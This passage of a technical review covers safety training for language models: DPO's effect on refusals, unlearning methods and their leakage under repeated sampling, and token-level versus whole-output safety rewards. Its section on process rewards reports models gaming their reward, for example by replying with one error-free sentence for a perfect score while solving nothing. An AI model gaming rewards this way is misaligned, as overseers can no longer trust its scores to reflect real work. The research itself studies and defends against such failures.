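They attribute large inner products mainly to tokens that the two answers share. To test this, they trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. With the one-word answers "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer gained probability. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the correct one lost probability, and it lost more with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients at the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those at the shared words were closely aligned.

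The experiment supports the explanation better than it supports the exact condition. According to the formula, the gradients measured in the two longer versions should have let the correct answer gain probability. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was not accurate enough.

The rise in the one-word case is compatible with Razin and colleagues' result because the two results rest on different assumptions. Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token gains probability when only the last layer can change and the model starts with equal probabilities for a set of candidate tokens. Razin and colleagues also let the internal state change, and this change shifts the probability of "Yes" in the example with "No" and "Never".

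### Corrections and later tests

The most common correction adds the ordinary likelihood loss on the preferred answer. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, methods with such a term consistently raised the preferred answer's probability. But their formulas show that the term also makes it harder to lower the rejected answer's probability when the two answers' gradients are similar. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding the term prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, and keeping more brought the problem back.

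Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its norm. To first order, the probability of the preferred answer then cannot fall, and that of the rejected answer cannot rise. They also sketch a loss that compares only the tokens that distinguish the two answers.

Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the penalty no longer acts on improbable text. On a small Qwen model, this made answers slightly worse before DPO but better afterwards. After four epochs, they beat the usual method's answers in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. If the rejected answers are harmful instructions, however, the first stage trains the model to write them, and the developer has to rely on DPO to undo that.

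Other corrections limit how hard training pushes down the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, traces the squeezing effect to rejected answers that the model already separates well from the preferred ones ("easy negatives"), because DPO does not always shrink their gradients enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that weakening the push on rejected answers markedly reduces the effect.

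All of this analysis concerns single steps or simplified models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whole training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They collected answers from the final model, then checked whether, at earlier points in training, the penalising part of the loss was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

With negative preference optimisation, where the loss consists only of a penalty, the penalty moved the model towards the final answers throughout training. With DPO, the penalty had no clear effect on prompts like those in training. On a different set of prompts, it moved the model away from the final answers early on and towards them later. In two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the penalties consistently moved the model away from the final answers and offset the part of the loss that raises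 the probability of good answers. The squeezing calculation therefore describes a pure penalty better than it describes a loss that also raises the probability of other answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues then trained models with a version of DPO that put more weight on the preferred answers at first and on the rejected ones later. This improved win rates in a test of general helpfulness for all the models they tried. They did not measure refusals, so it is unclear whether the schedule would prevent the failure that Razin and colleagues found.

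### Reading risky text without learning to write it

A developer can also avoid teaching a model to write toxic text during pretraining. Leaving such text out of the data makes the model worse at recognising it, so *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text and changes the loss. Its method, SLUNG, labels each token as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens get the usual loss, while high-risk tokens get either no loss or the unlikelihood penalty but stay visible as context. If an insult is followed by a calm reply, the model learns to predict the reply from the insult without learning to predict the insult.

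SLUNG was tested by continuing the pretraining of OLMo 1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Models trained with either version of SLUNG produced less toxic text than a model trained in the ordinary way on the same documents. A simple classifier that read their internal states also recognised toxic comments better than one that read the ordinary model's.

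The penalty also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless text. Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit posts (lower is better) was 17.4 after ordinary training, 17.1 when high-risk tokens were excluded from the loss, and 17.9 with the penalty. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit-like writing in general.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked it questions about the authors.

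| Training | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Usual loss on all tokens | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| No loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Penalty on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. After SLUNG training, it wrote "she" or "he" or rephrased the sentence, so in this case the probability moved to harmless wording. Leaving the names out of the loss worked almost as well as penalising them, which suggests that much of the benefit came from not teaching the model to write them.

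Names and insults are easy to label token by token, but labels for burglary instructions would have to cover whole passages. The toxicity test also used greedy decoding, which misses most rare outputs. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues leave resistance to jailbreaks for future work.

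## Does unlearned content return when the model is sampled many times?

A developer can remove a private fact or a dangerous procedure from a model by retraining it without the data, but this is usually too expensive for a large model. The alternative is to try to make the model unlearn the content. Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, so a model can pass them and still produce the removed content in some of its sampled answers.

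### What the losses constrain

For a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ from the forget set, gradient ascent minimises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. This quantity has no lower bound, so training keeps reducing it long after the answer has become improbable. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports that a model trained this way answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". A common variant, GradDiff, adds the ordinary training loss on texts the model should retain.

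Negative preference optimisation (NPO) depends on $r = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the answer's probability relative to its value before unlearning. The gradient of its loss is

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

This is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. Because $r$ is computed over the complete answer, a drop in one token's probability can make it small. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training makes the first token of the answer 10,000 times less probable without changing the others. The weight then drops to about 0.02 at every position, although the model would still complete the answer if it wrote that first token.

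Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on the model's internal state $M(x)$ at one layer. It minimises

$$\|M(x) - c\,u\|^2$$

on the forget set, where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ a chosen length, and keeps $M(x)$ close to its old value on other texts. This scrambles an intermediate step of the computation, but no term in the loss refers to the probability of any answer. None of the three losses limits the total probability of a fact in all its possible wordings.

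Researchers mostly test unlearning methods on three benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a model that has learned them all must then forget what it learned about some of those authors. MUSE tests whether a model can forget real news articles or books. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge, for example about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

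### Leakage over many samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues give each sampled answer a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten content it reveals. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected highest score among $k$ answers. To estimate it from $n$ answers when partial scores are possible, they sort the scores as $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, set $s_{(0)} = 0$, and compute

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_{(j)}-s_{(j-1)}\big)\left(1-\binom{j-1}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right).$$

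The estimate averages the highest scores from all groups of $k$ answers. Each group is a sample of $k$ independent answers, so the estimate is correct on average, and it varies less than the highest score from a single group.

Suppose every score is 0 or 1, 2 of 200 answers leak, and a user will take 64. The estimated chance of a leak is

$$1-\binom{198}{64}\Big/\binom{200}{64} = 1-\frac{136 \times 135}{200 \times 199} \approx 54\%.$$

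Putting the observed rate of 1% into the formula for repeated sampling would give 47%, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average. The unbiased estimate is still rough for a single question, since one leak instead of two would give 32% and three would give 69%. Averaging over all 400 TOFU questions removes most of this noise. In 25 repeated evaluations of one unlearned model, the standard deviation was at most 0.7 percentage points.

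Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question. On TOFU, the task was to make a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, forget 20 authors. They used a classifier to judge whether each answer implied the correct one, because word overlap can be badly misleading. For example, the answer that an author "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy" scored 0.8 for overlap, although the correct genre was historical fiction.

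The table shows how often the correct answer appeared in samples from the full distribution at temperature 1. The retrained model's training data covered 180 authors and excluded the 20 in the forget set. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimisation problems. NPO+ENT adds an entropy penalty to NPO, and LoUK is another recent method.

| Model | Greedy answer | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
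|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO+ENT | 25.2% | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | not given | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| Retrained | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Leakage rises steeply with the number of samples for every model, and the ranking of the models can change. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single answer, but more often across 128 answers.

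The average leak rate for single answers doesn't show most of this. For NPO, it is about 20% under both greedy decoding and sampling, because two changes nearly cancel out. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raises the rate from 0% to 10.7% on the 81% of questions with a safe greedy answer, and lowers it from 100% to 62.4% on the other 19%.

The answers in MUSE-News are short keywords, so the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output. NPO's average best score rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128, and BLUR-NPO's rose from 0.12 to 0.79.

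### When sampling reveals little

With a top-p threshold of 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant as more samples were drawn, even at temperature 1. At that threshold, the sampler keeps only the most probable token whenever its probability is at least 20%, so it behaves almost like greedy decoding. When sampling used the full distribution, leakage grew with the number of samples even at a temperature of 0.2. A provider could therefore reduce leakage by setting a low threshold, but anyone who runs the model can raise the threshold again.

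NPO on WMDP is the other exception. Its accuracy stayed at 26%, about the level of random guessing, for any number of samples and all sampling settings, probably because NPO damaged the model. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94.2% of the time. Its free-form answers were often gibberish. RMU left the model more usable, but its free-form answers leaked more as the number of samples grew.

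Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn had already argued in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that greedy tests miss most of a model's output distribution. They introduced the first formal framework for evaluating that distribution, with bounds on leakage and estimates of its mean and spread. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that the paper analyses single answers instead of repeated attempts, and that it measures leakage on TOFU by word overlap. The word-overlap objection is stronger, because the risk over repeated attempts can be calculated from single-answer leak probabilities if these are known for each question.

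Scholten and colleagues also proposed the entropy penalty in NPO+ENT. It makes the model's outputs less varied, which helps only if the answer the model usually gives is safe. In the table, NPO+ENT leaks slightly more than plain NPO at every number of samples.

Both evaluations keep the wording of the question fixed. *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning* (Cheng, Huang and Wang, 2025) varies the wording and samples several answers to each version.

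### How one token brings back the rest

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 answers per MUSE-News question from an unlearned model. For the answers that leaked unlearned content, they looked up the probability of each token after the first sensitive one. One question asked for the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the "4" had an average probability of 18%, the following "5" had 64%, and the last digits had 86%.

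Unlearning seems to have made the start of the answer improbable without doing much to the continuation, the same pattern as in shallow alignment.

The example is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. It averages only two answers. Many prices also end in 50, so a model that had never seen the article might be confident about the last digits too. Comparing these probabilities with those of a model retrained without the article would show how much of the confidence comes from the article.

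### Retained knowledge or a lucky guess?

The retrained model in the TOFU table was never trained on the answers, but it still gives the correct one at least once in 128 samples for 62.2% of the questions, so failed unlearning can't explain that rate. The rate is 12 percentage points higher for NPO and 21 points higher for GradDiff, but lower for BLUR-NPO and LoUK. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is therefore too strong for those last two methods on TOFU.

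*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found that a model trained without the forget set gave many correct answers on TOFU, including some that seemed hard to infer. It suggests that the retained and forgotten examples are similar enough for the model to generalise from one to the other. Some facts, such as an author's genre, are also easy to guess because there are few possible answers. Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests, where a model that picks one of four options at random on each try has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries.

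Comparing models' answers to individual questions can help distinguish memory from guessing. When asked about the main field of one invented author's books, the retrained model gave psychology as its most revealing answer in 128 samples, while NPO and BLUR-NPO both produced the correct answer, leadership. The MUSE-News examples are less convincing because the retrained model also answered correctly. Within 64 samples, it found that bus route 666 will be renumbered 669. It also gave the right number of job cuts at Vodafone and the right amount of stolen data in another story.

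Other evidence does point to retained knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* used a language model to rate how similar the answers after unlearning were to the original ones. Answers from the model unlearned with NPO were considerably more similar than those of a retrained model, so guessing can't explain all of the resemblance.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on the internal states at each layer of unlearned models, using part of the forget set, and tested whether the decoder could recover the rest. The paper concludes that, on all three benchmarks, current methods mainly stop the model from expressing the content and leave it in the internal states. But a decoder trained on similar facts can also guess the rest, so this test too needs a retrained model as a control. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for this comparison between the internal states of the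 unlearned and retrained models.

Whether a correct guess matters depends on why the developer wanted the content removed. For private facts, a model retrained without them is a fair standard, since someone who gets many conflicting answers usually can't tell which one is true. Burglary instructions do the same harm whether the model memorized them or inferred them, so a retrained model that produced them would also fail.

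### Selecting the tokens to forget

One kind of repair treats tokens differently because most tokens in a forgotten text are harmless. In "Hsiao Yun-Hwa is part of the LGBTQ+ community", only a few tokens carry the private fact, and penalising the others damages the model's general language without removing any private information. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) separates unwanted words from general ones and uses a different loss for each.

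In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) subtract a fixed amount from the logit of each token to forget and train the model to match the resulting distribution. Unlike gradient ascent, this has a definite target. A focused version applies the loss only to nouns or named entities. If the amount is 10, one of the settings they tested, a token's probability falls from 99% to 0.45%. Greedy decoding would no longer choose the token, but if 128 samples reached the same position, there would still be a 44% chance of it appearing there at least once.

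Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, find the important tokens by hiding the nouns in the question and measuring how much the probability of each answer token changes. They combine this with the model's uncertainty at each position and apply the loss only to the top 20% of tokens. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, this reduced NPO's score for extractable forgotten text from 0.21 to 0.08 and raised the score for retained text from 0.47 to 0.66. The gains on WMDP were smaller, with accuracy on the biology questions falling from 34.7% to 32.8% and general knowledge rising from 54.8% to 56.9%. They call their baselines "sequence-level" because the baselines treat all tokens alike, even where the loss is an ordinary sum over tokens. They did not test whether an attacker could recover the content by probing or further training.

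*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) learns which tokens to forget as unlearning proceeds. A token counts as worth forgetting if the model can suppress it without getting worse on the texts it should keep. A linear function of the model's internal state gives each token a weight, and training alternates between updating this function and updating the model.

Their experiments also show that finding the right tokens is not enough. They compared gradient ascent with a saturated loss, $p^{\beta}\log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This loss reaches its minimum at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, so it does not push the probability all the way to zero. The score below is the percentage reduction in leakage, using the worst result over reworded questions, minus the percentage loss on retained facts. All rows use Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU.

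| Token selection | Forget loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| None | Saturated | 41.5 |
| Correct labels | Saturated | 86.2 |
| Learned weights | Gradient ascent | 27.2 |
| Learned weights | Saturated | 58.5 |
| Learned weights | Saturated, adjusted for uncertain weights | 78.1 |

Gradient ascent with perfect labels did slightly worse than the saturated loss with no selection. The focused version of UNDIAL scored 35.4, although it nearly matched the best learned method on a measure that is based on the original text and takes less compute. Testing only for the original wording would therefore have missed the difference between these two methods.

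PALU, the method in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, acts on even fewer tokens, only the first three of each sensitive passage. At those positions, it pulls the 5,000 highest logits towards a common value so that no candidate stands out. Extending it beyond three tokens brought almost no gain, and adjusting only the highest logit made the model useless. On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-3.1-8B, PALU scored 0.92 and NPO scored 0.63 on a statistical measure of similarity to the retrained model, where 1 is a perfect match.

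PALU deliberately blocks only the start of each passage, so an attacker who supplies the first three tokens might get the rest. The tests did not include this kind of prefilling. Some indirect evidence suggests that later tokens change too. When given the true preceding text, the PALU model predicted 65% of tokens correctly, compared with 62% for the retrained model. But that average includes many common words, so it is weak evidence about the end of a name or a number.

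PALU also suppresses some texts too much. In one test, an observer tries to tell forgotten texts from unseen ones by the probability the model assigns them. A result of 0.5 means the observer can only guess, and a result near 0 means the forgotten texts are consistently less probable. The retrained model scored 0.36 and PALU 0.14. Such low probabilities could reveal which texts the developer removed.

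### Training on the model's own answers

The other kind of repair is to search the model's outputs for content it was meant to unlearn. A penalty on one wording can shift probability to its paraphrases, so *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* also penalises the outputs to which the model assigns the highest probability. It calls this bootstrapping and proposes a token-level version, BS-T, and a sequence-level version, BS-S.

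BS-T replaces the single token to forget with a mixture. A share $1-\lambda$ of the penalty falls on that token, and a share $\lambda$ is spread over the model's $k$ most probable tokens in proportion to their probabilities. For a step of size $\eta$, the logit of another token in this group changes by

$$\eta\, p_i\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{m}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability and $m$ is the total probability of the group. Its logit therefore falls only if $\lambda$ is larger than $m$, and a confident model has an $m$ close to 1.

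In the earlier burglary example, treated as a choice between three tokens, one step of gradient ascent raised the probability of the paraphrase from 60% to 81% and lowered that of the refusal from 10% to 8%. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and both harmful answers in the group, one step of BS-T raises the paraphrase only to 71% and leaves the refusal at 10%.

BS-S samples complete, high-probability answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Training can then use any forget loss, including BS-T. The table compares BS-S and BS-T with NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using a TOFU score that combines forgetting and usefulness (higher is better).

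| Share of TOFU to forget | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Across three model sizes and three forget sets, BS-S beat BS-T in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.05. On WMDP, both reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 26%, but accuracy on general knowledge was 54% with BS-S and 52% with BS-T. The advantage of using complete answers is consistent but small, and BS-T needs less computation. The paper describes greedy decoding as a stricter test than sampling, but the TOFU results on repeated sampling contradict this.

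Reisizadeh and colleagues train directly against leaks in sampled answers. Their method, RULE, samples 20 answers to each forget question, adds those that leak to the forget set, and continues unlearning. It repeats this for three rounds and also adds to the training data good answers to questions the model should still be able to answer. The forget loss can still be a sum over tokens, as in GradDiff, but the added texts come from the current model, as in on-policy training.

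On TOFU, RULE with the GradDiff loss leaked unlearned content on 0.1% of questions when the model was sampled once and 4.1% when it was sampled 128 times. With GradDiff alone, the rates were 26.1% and 83.5%. RULE scored 0.397 on retained facts, slightly above the model's 0.369 before unlearning. A related method that trains the model towards its own safer answers leaked on 14.9% of questions in 128 samples, and its score on retained facts fell to 0.235. RULE took about two hours, while the initial unlearning took ten minutes.

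The TOFU result is probably too optimistic. The same classifier selected the leaking answers for training and counted leaks in the test, and RULE trained on the same forget questions it was tested on. On MUSE-News, where the training and test questions did not overlap, the improvement was much smaller. The highest score among 128 samples averaged 0.68 for RULE, compared with 0.79 for the BLUR-NPO model it started from (lower is better). With one sample, RULE did slightly worse than BLUR-NPO, scoring 0.15 compared with 0.12.

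A leak rate of 4.1% is also far below the retrained model's 62.2%. Such a low rate would be desirable for dangerous instructions. But if the unlearned content is a private fact with only a few possible values, a model that gives every value except the true one could reveal the fact by elimination.

### Rewards for forgetting

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, but scores each complete answer. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) samples several answers to the same question and gives each a reward of 1 if it avoids the content to be forgotten and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more probable. *RULE* (2025), a different method with the same name as the one above, rewards refusals on forbidden questions and informative answers on permitted ones. It first fine-tunes the model to refuse,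 so the samples include some refusals to reward.

The choice of reward determines what the model does instead of leaking. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) describes several options. The simplest gives 1 to any answer without a forbidden phrase, so a refusal, a paraphrase that avoids the phrase and fluent nonsense all earn full marks. Another uses

$$0.4F + 0.6NF,$$

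where $F$ is 1 if the answer contains no forbidden phrase and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is a classifier's probability that the answer is not a refusal. A clear refusal then earns 0.4 and a clean answer that engages with the question earns 1. A third option rewards refusal itself.

Rare leaks are hard to remove with any method that learns from samples. If one answer in 200 leaks, a group of eight contains a leak only 4% of the time. In the other groups, every answer avoids the forbidden phrase and scores 1 under the simplest reward, so the model learns nothing about avoiding the leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method draws 20 samples per question, but even that would catch such a leak in only about one round in ten. A user who takes 128 samples would see it 47% of the time.

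No study directly compares the two kinds of repair under repeated sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested none of the token-selecting methods, and the papers that propose those methods measure forgetting in other ways. The results are consistent with complementary roles, in which token selection limits damage to the rest of the model and sampled answers reveal wordings that the forget set lacks. BS-S with the BS-T loss already combines a token-level penalty with sampled answers, but it applies the penalty at every position instead of only the sensitive ones.

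## Should a safety reward score single tokens or whole outputs?

Harm depends on the complete answer, so a natural reward for safety training is one score for all of it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI scores sampled answers for safety and helpfulness and gives a truly unsafe answer no reward, however helpful. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a moderation program gives each answer to a harmful request one harmfulness score. But a single score for several hundred tokens gives little information about which of them caused the harm.

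### The gradient of a whole-output score

Let $R(x,y)$ be the score of the complete answer. Training maximises its average, $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Only $\pi$ depends on the model's parameters, and $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, so the gradient is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big].$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction to move the parameters to make token $t$ more probable. REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected score by sampling answers, multiplying the sum of $g_t$ over each answer's tokens by that answer's score $R$, and averaging the results. It doesn't differentiate $R$, so the score can come from a classifier or a person.

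When a reward scores the whole output, every token in an answer gets the same multiplier. If a harmful answer scores −1, the update makes all its tokens less probable, even "the". This is right on average, because "the" also occurs in harmless answers and the effects cancel. But this can take many samples.

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, each a choice between two equally probable options with its own parameter, and only the first choice determines whether the answer is harmful. A harmful answer scores −1 and a harmless one scores 0. Developers usually subtract the average score, here −0.5, which reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. Every sampled answer then gives the correct gradient for the first token, −0.25. The other 499 tokens have a true gradient of zero, but each gets +0.25 or −0.25 at random. Their combined noise has a length of $0.25\sqrt{499}$, or about 5.6,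 which is 22 times the size of the first token's gradient. Averaging over about 500 answers reduces the noise to the size of that gradient.

The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each decision contributed to an outcome. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Marvin Minsky. For harm, the exact solution in principle is to score each token by the change in risk it causes, $\Delta_t$. This leaves the average gradient unchanged and, in the example, removes all the noise.

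Scoring each token this way requires knowing the risk after every prefix. Some methods train a second network, called a value model, to estimate such quantities. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a value model is usually about as large as the language model and hard to make reliable for long answers. The alternative is to sample many continuations of each prefix, which takes even more computation.

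### Scores for tokens and steps

Dividing the answer's score $r$ among its tokens by a fixed rule takes less compute. *Robust Critics* (2026), which trains models to resist attacks over several turns, discusses two common rules. One gives every token the same share, while the other gives the token at position $i$ of $L$ the amount $r\gamma^{L-i}$, so later tokens get more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 500 tokens, the first token gets 0.7% of what the last one gets, although the first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses. The paper instead scores tokens by their marginal contribution.

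Another option is to train a classifier that scores tokens directly. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers of *Qwen3Guard*, a family of safety classifiers, labeled single tokens by sampling continuations of each prefix and judging whether they were safe. They found that a harmless token can have many unsafe continuations, so they also had a language model judge each flagged prefix by its existing text alone. This second check suits a classifier that marks where unsafe text begins. In a reward, it would discard useful information, since "Sure, here's a detailed guide" is harmless in itself but greatly raises the risk of an unsafe continuation.

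Some evidence suggests that token scores can help with safety. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) added to DPO a classifier's harm scores for the tokens in rejected answers. GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers as more harmless than those after ordinary DPO and about as helpful.

Scoring tokens in isolation can rate a harmful answer as safer than a refusal. Suppose a stranger asks an assistant with access to a family's messages how to get into their house. It replies, "They are away until Sunday. The spare key is under the blue pot. The alarm code is 4471." A classifier that sees one word at a time might give every word of this reply a safety score of 0.99. In the refusal "I won't help you break into a house", the same classifier might give "break" and "into" 0.3 each and the other words 0.99. The refusal would then average 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the harmful answer.

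Better scores for the separate pieces cannot solve this. Suppose a burglar needs both the key and the code, so an answer is harmful only if it reveals both. If each fact has its own score and the scores add up, then

$$S(\text{both}) + S(\text{neither}) = S(\text{key only}) + S(\text{code only}).$$

For harm, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no choice of separate scores can satisfy the equation. If the classifier is also given the prefix, it can penalise the code only when the key has already appeared. The text used to compute each score therefore matters more than the number of scores an answer gets.

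### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which intermediate rewards are safe to add. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and a language model is a policy for choosing tokens. Pick any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each prefix. When a token extends the prefix $s$ to $s'$, add the reward

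$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Without a discount, $\gamma$ is 1 and the extra rewards for a complete answer add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(y_{\le t}) - \Phi(y_{<t})\big] = \Phi(y) - \Phi(\varnothing),$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. If finished answers have a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(\varnothing)$ for every answer to the prompt. All answers gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also show that this form is necessary, in the sense that other added rewards can change the best policy unless one knows more about the task.

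Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. As a result, the program rode in circles around the starting point.

For safety, a natural potential is the negative of the risk after each prefix. In the original burglary example, the risk starts at 0.54, rises to 0.9 after the harmful opening and falls to 0 after any other opening. A harmful answer scores −1 at the end.

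| Answer | Score alone | Reward for the opening | Reward for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, then instructions | −1 | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.46 |
| Harmful opening, then refusal | 0 | −0.36 | +0.90 | +0.54 |
| Refusal from the start | 0 | +0.54 | 0 | +0.54 |

Each token's reward is the change in risk with its sign reversed, and every total is 0.54 above the original score. The model gets a large reward for turning back from a harmful start, but it can't gain by starting harmfully just to collect that reward.

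A reward could instead add 0.2 for every safety warning. Burglary instructions that score −1 on their own would then score −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 with six warnings, more than a plain refusal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favour longer outputs in this way. Giving the bonus only once per output avoids the accumulation but can still change which output scores highest.

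*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the theorem of Ng and colleagues to show that its method of spreading a whole-output reward over tokens doesn't change which policy is best. It concludes that the method has no downside if training reaches that policy. Safety training may stop well before reaching it, as in the burglary example, where the risk after the harmful opening hardly fell.

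*Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the guarantee also assumes a fixed potential and no longer applies directly if the potential changes with the policy. The risk after a prefix does change as the model learns, so a developer could estimate it once, from the starting model, and keep that estimate fixed. The rewards would then become less accurate guides to individual tokens, but their total would still rank complete answers correctly.

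### How models exploit step rewards

Many reasoning systems use process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Researchers have studied the weaknesses of these models mainly in mathematics, where they can compare the reward with the correctness of the final answer.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition problems using only scores from process reward models. One of these reward models checked each step for errors, and a solution's score was its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the small model was getting a perfect reward and its accuracy had fallen to 0%. It had learned to reply only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", a sentence that contains no mistakes.

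A second process reward model estimated the probability of success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The small model could hardly solve these problems to begin with, so its low accuracy is weaker evidence than the effect of rephrasing its solutions. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when the researchers rephrased the solutions, so style accounted for 43% of the gain.

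The way training combines step scores also affects what a model learns. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found that adding the scores up made training collapse almost immediately. Their process reward model gave high scores to sentences that planned a solution, so the model being trained learned to plan and never solve anything. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models exploited two other reward rules in opposite ways. When the reward included the average step score, models split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the reward was the share of correct steps, they put the entire solution into one step, which earned the full score if that step was correct. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

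Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the worst step, every step up to $w$ gets the worst score and every later step gets zero. With this change, training on process rewards took about 30% as many training steps to match the performance of training on the correctness of final answers. Their best model also used correctness checks for 10% of the problems and averaged 53.3% accuracy on five benchmarks.

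The minimum is attractive for safety because good sentences can't compensate for a harmful one. Suppose an answer has nine sentences that score 0.9 and one that scores −1. Its total is 7.1, while a refusal of three sentences that each score 0.9 totals only 2.7. Under the minimum, the harmful answer gets −1 and the refusal gets 0.9. But the minimum does not help with the key and the alarm code if each sentence looks fine by itself. It also rewards saying nothing, as in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, so it would need a separate reward for helpfulness.

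Models can exploit whole-output scores too, for example by writing longer answers or agreeing with the user. They can exploit step rewards in more ways, because they can also change the number and type of steps.

### Training on the score of a complete sequence

Sequence-level training began in machine translation and related tasks, where researchers wanted to optimise the quality score they used for testing. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, minimised the expected loss of a complete translation,

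$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y, y^*),$$

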